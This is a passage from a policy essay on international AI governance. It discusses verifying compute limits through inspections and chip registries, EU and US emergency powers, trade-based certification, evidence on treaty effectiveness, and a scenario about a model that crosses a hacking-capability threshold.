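The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold, which about 30 models had already passed by 2025. So the agreement would stop frontier development rather than supervise it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models of a given size more capable. They admit that the plan would give up useful technology, end America's lead and risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

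The limits are also so low that compliance is hard to verify. At 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors have only days to detect a training run, and satellites can't find the small groups of chips it could use. The restrictions on research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes reviewing training data and monitoring known chips, but these measures can't rule out research at undeclared sites, as the paper acknowledges.

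Another problem is that the council must approve short-notice "challenge" inspections by unanimous consent. On the summary's wording, either government could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. This brings back the veto over which the Baruch Plan failed. A refusal would at least be a warning, and each country would keep its own spies and satellites.

Governments that reject the draft's aim could still use much of it. They could adopt the chip registry and inspections with a limit of 10²⁶, or with no limit and only a duty to announce large training runs. MIRI's suggested path starts similarly, with each country tracking its chips and warning the other of major training runs.

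### What ten visits are worth

If inspectors have a 20% chance of discovering a violation on each visit to a site, and the visits are independent, the chance that they miss it on ten visits in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. They therefore have about an 89% chance of discovering it at least once. Even fairly weak inspections can be a strong deterrent if there are enough of them.

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. If each inspection had a 20% chance of detecting a violation, three would give a 49% chance of detection and seven would give 79%. Daley notes that neither side's number of inspections came from a technical expert. Both were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

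The visits may not be independent, though. Inspectors tend to use the same instruments, see the same rooms and rely on records from the same officials. Suppose their methods can detect only half of all violations, and each visit has a 40% chance of finding any one of those. The average chance of detection is still 20% per visit, but ten visits now find only about 50% of violations, and twenty visits find almost no more.

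Adding a different method helps much more than extra visits. If a whistleblower programme had a 30% chance of revealing any violation in the same period, regardless of what the inspectors could see, the total chance of detection would rise from 50% to 65%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six largely separate layers of checks: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Even these layers are not fully independent, since a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

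More checks also bring more false alarms. Ten visits a year to each of 500 data centres would be 5,000 visits, nearly twice the IAEA's total for 2014. If only 1% of them wrongly indicated a violation, the agency would have 50 false alarms a year, some in the most sensitive American or Chinese buildings. The agreement should specify in advance how the parties will follow up an unclear result, because otherwise each one could become a diplomatic crisis.

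### Objections

The most obvious objection to counting chips is that software is easy to copy, so neither chip counts nor a recall can bring back a model once its weights are public or stolen. Counting chips can still show whether anyone is training a more dangerous model. It can also help detect large deployments, because running millions of copies of an agent takes many chips.

The fall in the amount of computing needed for a given ability, described earlier, does more damage to verification. Koopmanschap and Barten split verification into checking known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as the sites needed get smaller. A registry that tracked every new chip from the factory would reduce the problem, because only chips sold before the agreement could then be missing. That is a reason to start the registry early, even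 if governments haven't agreed what to limit. Ansari adds that the registry depends on only a handful of factories making the chips, and that this may change.

Inspections also expose secrets. An inspector who can confirm that a company isn't training a forbidden model may learn how it trains the permitted ones. Daley argues that better tools can make this worse, because software that finds more violations in a company's records can also find more secrets there. The neutron detector offers a partial solution, since it answered one question about a missile and revealed little else. The locked-room tests are meant to provide similarly narrow measurements, but they aren't ready. The Lowy Institute proposes that inspectors come from countries such as Australia, which have no frontier laboratory to favour. China may not regard an American ally as neutral, as the article acknowledges, so the teams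 would also need people from other countries.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, consider it close to impossible at present that the United States and China would admit outside inspectors. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China can't accept outside access to model weights and training. Wilkinson and colleagues expect this to change only after a crisis.

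Governments may keep refusing inspections, but they have changed their minds before. Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies for forty years, then admitted them under the 1987 missile treaty. Monitoring can also begin before a treaty takes effect. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests has never come into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it, yet its monitoring stations have detected North Korea's tests. Cankaya concedes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that being able to verify a deal probably won't make anyone want one. The argument for funding the research now is that leaders who do want a deal after a crisis won't be able to wait eight years for the equipment.

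The last objection is that monitoring gives power to whoever controls it. Newspapers revealed in 1999 that American intelligence agencies had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and later inspectors were suspected of spying too. AI hardware could allow something worse, because if chips need a licence from abroad to keep running, the issuer can shut down computers in another country's hospitals as well as its laboratories. Baker and colleagues would restrict the checks to very large computing projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. A simpler safeguard for a first agreement would be to use meters that can report on a country's computers but can't turn them off, though the reports could still embarrass its government.

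## Responding when a limit is crossed

An inspector or a meter can show that a training run has passed its limit, but somebody then has to stop it. A developer that crosses a threshold by accident will often accept help. If an incident is spreading, the owners of thousands of computers may have to act at once, whatever the developer wants. A government that is cheating will probably deny it and protect the company involved. Existing powers are much better suited to dealing with an honest developer than with a cheating government.

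### Emergency meetings

UN members can meet quickly. Any nine of the Security Council's 15 members can put a subject on its agenda, and no veto applies because the vote is procedural. If a veto then blocks action, nine members can call the General Assembly into an emergency special session within 24 hours. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on a Friday. The Assembly met the following Monday, and by Wednesday 141 states had voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

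A meeting achieves more when the developer's government wants to cooperate. It can give every country the same technical findings, so that ministries don't each issue different instructions to their power companies. But nobody at the UN has the job of calling states together when a model crosses a threshold. The Call for Control suggests giving that job to a new institution.

### Orders from the developer's own government

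The government of the country where a developer operates has the most direct power over it, because its police can enter the building. In the United States, the government may not know when it needs to use that power. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, wrote in October 2026 that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on this had stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September doesn't require reports to regulators either. The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but it is not a regulator and can't impose one.

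The American government has little capacity to check what a company tells it. According to Lee and Hedlin, its main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute. If a developer refused to stop, the government would probably have to rely on emergency or export powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

China's government has broad authority over its technology companies, and its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. However, the regulator shares oversight of AI with the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other bodies. In an emergency, several agencies that share a broad power may act more slowly than one agency with a narrow power.

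Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that governments write emergency powers into law beforehand and define the conditions that activate them. A government could then demand data from a company, restrict a system temporarily and alert other countries. Courts would supervise the use of these powers.

An automatic trigger will sometimes go off by mistake, since tests of AI agents can contain many faults. One safeguard would be for the first restriction to expire after two weeks unless a judge renews it. An expiry date alone is not enough, as Congress showed by repeatedly extending the temporary powers in the Patriot Act.

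### The EU's power to restrict and fine

The European Commission has had the clearest legal powers over frontier models since August 2026, when its enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. It can use them in stages:

1. A panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a specific risk.
2. The Commission can demand documents, and can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
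3. If it finds serious grounds for concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
4. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.
5. If the developer breaks the rules or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The threat of losing the EU market matters more than the fine. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, and that making its model safe would cost €3 billion in delayed sales. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would pay it and carry on. Losing the EU market would cost the company up to €10 billion a year in sales, which gives it a strong financial reason to comply.

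Withdrawing the model would also hurt the European hospitals and businesses that use it. The Commission will find it easier to carry out its threat of withdrawal if these users can switch to another model, so fallback plans also strengthen enforcement. The Act also doesn't cover purely military systems.

### Refusing products from uncertified countries

"International Governance of Civilian AI" (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to put pressure on governments. A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, after checking whether their rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Member countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

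Similar arrangements already exist. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-destroying gases with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to join. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It can't fine anyone, but banks become wary of the countries it names. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that a listing reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

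The effect of refusing uncertified AI services depends on how much the members buy. Suppose a country sells €20 billion of AI services abroad each year and thinks lax rules are worth €5 billion a year to its industry. It gains from certification once members account for more than a quarter of those sales. A small exporter would soon reach that point. But the United States has a huge home market, and most importers have few other places to buy frontier AI, so refusing American products might hurt the members more than the Americans.

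Customs officers would also struggle to apply the rule. They can test a canister for a banned gas, but they can't tell from a gearbox which AI model helped design it. The scheme would work better for AI services sold directly, and it covers only civilian AI.

### The Security Council and the veto

Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council its strongest powers. Once the Council decides that something threatens international peace, it can order every member to cut trade, financial or communications links with a country or group. If that isn't enough, it can authorise force. The threat doesn't have to be military. In 2014, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, although it didn't invoke Chapter VII.

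A Security Council decision under Chapter VII needs nine votes and no veto. The Charter requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto measures against an American developer, and China could veto measures against a Chinese one. Most of the largest known AI clusters are in those two countries, so Chapter VII is least useful where most of the danger is likely to arise.

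The UN Security Council could still help against a threat that no permanent member wants to protect, such as a criminal group running a stolen AI model. In 2004, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which used Chapter VII of the UN Charter to require every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make it a crime to release AI agents that copy themselves onto other computers. This would fill gaps in national laws without accusing any government, though each state would still be responsible for enforcement within its borders.

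### Whether treaties work

All these powers would be stronger under a treaty, but treaties often achieve less than intended. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed statistical studies of treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They combined the results of the 82 better studies.

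The review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some may have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to a reduction. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

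Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That is discouraging for an AI agreement built on incident reports and inspections, though nobody can fairly punish a violation without first detecting it. Treaties also seemed to achieve less as more countries took part in the negotiations, which is a reason to favour small groups.

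The review has several limits:

- **Choice:** Governments choose which treaties to join. If they accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, enforcement will look effective even if it changes nothing.
- **Coverage:** There are more than 250,000 treaties and only 224 studies, and the review left out agreements between just two countries. It therefore can't say how well a deal between the United States and China would work.
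- **Measurement:** To compare child labour with pollution, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can score higher than a big one in a small study.
- **Rare disasters:** A treaty that prevents a catastrophe leaves nothing to count. No comparison of countries can show how many nuclear wars arms control has prevented.

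Studies also found that treaties had the largest effects when they were signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when they came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. Governments may instead sign once they have already decided to change. Either way, a treaty that is signed and then carries no penalties for years is a poor model for AI.

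Trager's scheme looks better in light of this review because it enforces a safety standard through trade. But it might not work as well as trade treaties do. Governments often keep those treaties because they profit from them, while a safety agreement requires them to give up an advantage now to prevent a harm that may never happen.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on binding international rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. Their reasoning runs as follows:

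1. The United States and China each put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and nobody can compel them to do otherwise.
2. A serious crisis can make inaction cost more than cooperation, and it allows leaders to bypass people who would normally block change.
3. This opportunity soon closes, as attention moves on and old interests recover.
4. Governments therefore have to prepare the agreements and institutions beforehand.

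One of three cases is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when more than $2 trillion in assets vanished and banks failed in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and understood how the panic spread. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the world's financial system, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms.

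The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier. Britain later reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had authority over the problem.

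COVID-19 caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, yet governments mostly responded separately. They argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and they had already weakened the World Health Organization. A pandemic agreement followed, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider much of it vague or non-binding.

They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

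The cases are stronger evidence for the advice to prepare than for the claim that agreement needs a crisis. Three examples are too few to show how often crises lead to good rules, and only the financial crisis led to major international reform. Even Basel III isn't a treaty, and it takes effect in each country only when that country writes it into its own law. Governments have also reached binding agreements without a disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases there, although much less was at stake than in AI.

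A larger problem is that the crisis has to be bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave governments able to negotiate, and nobody can choose its size. Waiting for a crisis means relying on trial and error, and with a civilisational risk the first error may be too large to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues don't recommend waiting, and say that crises are not desirable.

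#### Texts and triggers prepared in advance

One useful proposal is to draft treaties before governments are ready to sign them. American officials had a full draft of limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted them in 2016 as an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. A draft AI treaty would set out the main duties, the definitions and the method of enforcement. It would be divided into parts, so that governments could use the part on biological weapons without waiting for agreement on financial markets.

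Chatham House also wants governments to agree on red lines, so that crossing one triggers a planned response. The network of national AI institutes could provide a team of experts able to work across borders. This is realistic because the network's members already test models together, but China would be outside the team at the start of any crisis.

#### What the incidents of 2026 produced

The events since July are an early, weak test of the argument. The table compares them with the three older cases.

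| Crisis | Harm to major powers | Agreement on the cause | Bodies ready to act | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 2007–08 | All together | Good | Central banks, finance ministries | New board and bank rules |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Widespread and random | Good | National cyber agencies | Clearer norms, few new rules |
| COVID-19 | All, with much blame | Poor | A weakened WHO | A pandemic agreement with weak duties |
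| AI break-ins, 2026 | Limited and uneven | Good on who, disputed on why | AI institutes without emergency powers | Voluntary texts and a promised US-China channel |

States adopted a binding convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. By the end of November 2026, more than four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the main international texts on AI were still declarations, recommendations and promises. Australia's government had accepted proposals for mandatory reporting, so national rules were developing ahead of international ones, as they did in Britain after WannaCry.

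The political argument in the United States also continued much as before. In November, President Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. A Democratic member of Congress responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

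Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the incidents were too small and too uneven in their damage to count as the kind of crisis they had in mind. But if every failure to agree means that the crisis was too small, nothing could disprove their theory. A fairer test, set now, would count the theory as wrong if an AI failure seriously harms both the United States and China, its cause is clear, and they still have no binding agreement two years later.

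Governments have also shown since July that they can make limited promises without first suffering a catastrophe. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their incident channel about ten weeks after the break-in. With a text prepared in advance, they might have agreed on something more exact, such as a list of reportable events and a reporting deadline in hours.

### A framework first, protocols later

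*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, proposes a two-part treaty that states could start before a crisis (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). States would first sign a short convention on the shared aims of spreading the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks and making decisions about its future legitimately. Separate protocols would then add specific duties, beginning with a protocol on public safety.

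The safety protocol would sort AI into four levels:

| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international rules |
| Higher | National licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until adequate safety measures exist |

A council of governments would make the political decisions, advised by a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it must eventually cover every country.

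Agreeing a general convention first and adding firm duties later has produced one clear success and one disappointment. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained hardly any firm duties, but the Montreal Protocol followed in two years and worked. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took another eight years to come into force and never bound the United States. Replacing fossil fuels was more expensive than replacing the ozone-destroying gases, which had fairly cheap substitutes. Governments would probably see stopping work on the most powerful AI as closer to giving up fossil fuels.

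A framework without protocols would also have broad aims and no penalties, like the treaties that did worst in the review by Hoffman and colleagues. Governments could reduce that danger by drafting the safety protocol alongside the convention and including trade penalties from the start. If they couldn't agree to adopt it, they would at least have a text ready for a crisis.

### An exercise: one model, forty countries

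Suppose governments have agreed on a capability threshold for hacking. An American company's model is in use in forty other countries, including all 27 members of the EU. Outside researchers then discover that, with a new set of tools, the model can break into well-defended power grids without human help. It has crossed the threshold, but nobody has yet used it for an attack.

| When | Who acts | What they do | Where present arrangements stop |
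|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The developer | Blocks the dangerous ability, saves its records and looks for copies outside its control | It follows its own safety framework, which it can rewrite |
| Same day | The American government | Confirms the finding and orders a restriction if the developer hesitates | No federal law specifically requires the developer to report |
| Same day | The American government | Warns the forty countries | The planned channel reaches only China, and no worldwide contact list exists |
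| First two days | Grid operators | Strengthen their defences and remove the model from critical work | Each country depends on its own planning |
| First week | Outside testers | Repeat the test and check that the block works | The network of AI institutes has no emergency role |
| First week | The EU and 13 other governments | Decide whether to restrict the model | One decision can cover the EU, but the other 13 need laws of their own |

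The developer should block the ability before anyone warns forty governments, because a secret that so many people share may soon reach an attacker. Chatham House distinguishes a circuit breaker, which interrupts dangerous outputs, from a kill switch, which stops the whole system. A kill switch could leave hospitals in forty countries without a tool they rely on, so the developer should use it only if the circuit breaker fails or an attack is under way.

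Some of the gaps in the table would take few resources to close. Congress could require developers to report within a day of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The forty governments could exchange telephone numbers and agree on who answers at night. The institutes could choose their emergency team now and rehearse with it.

Suppose the American government decides the model is too valuable to restrict. The Commission can still take it off the European market, and the 13 other governments can follow if their laws allow it. Together they can protect many of their own users and cost the company a lot of money. They can't make the company stop running the model in the United States, where a thief or a careless employee could still cause it to attack their power grids. The United States would veto a Security Council order requiring the company to stop.

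If the company has published the weights, neither it nor its government can block the ability everywhere, and market restrictions won't stop an attacker who already has a copy. The forty countries would have to find the weaknesses in their grids, perhaps using the same model to search, and repair them before somebody else found them. They could do that without a treaty, but those with few engineers would need help from the others.
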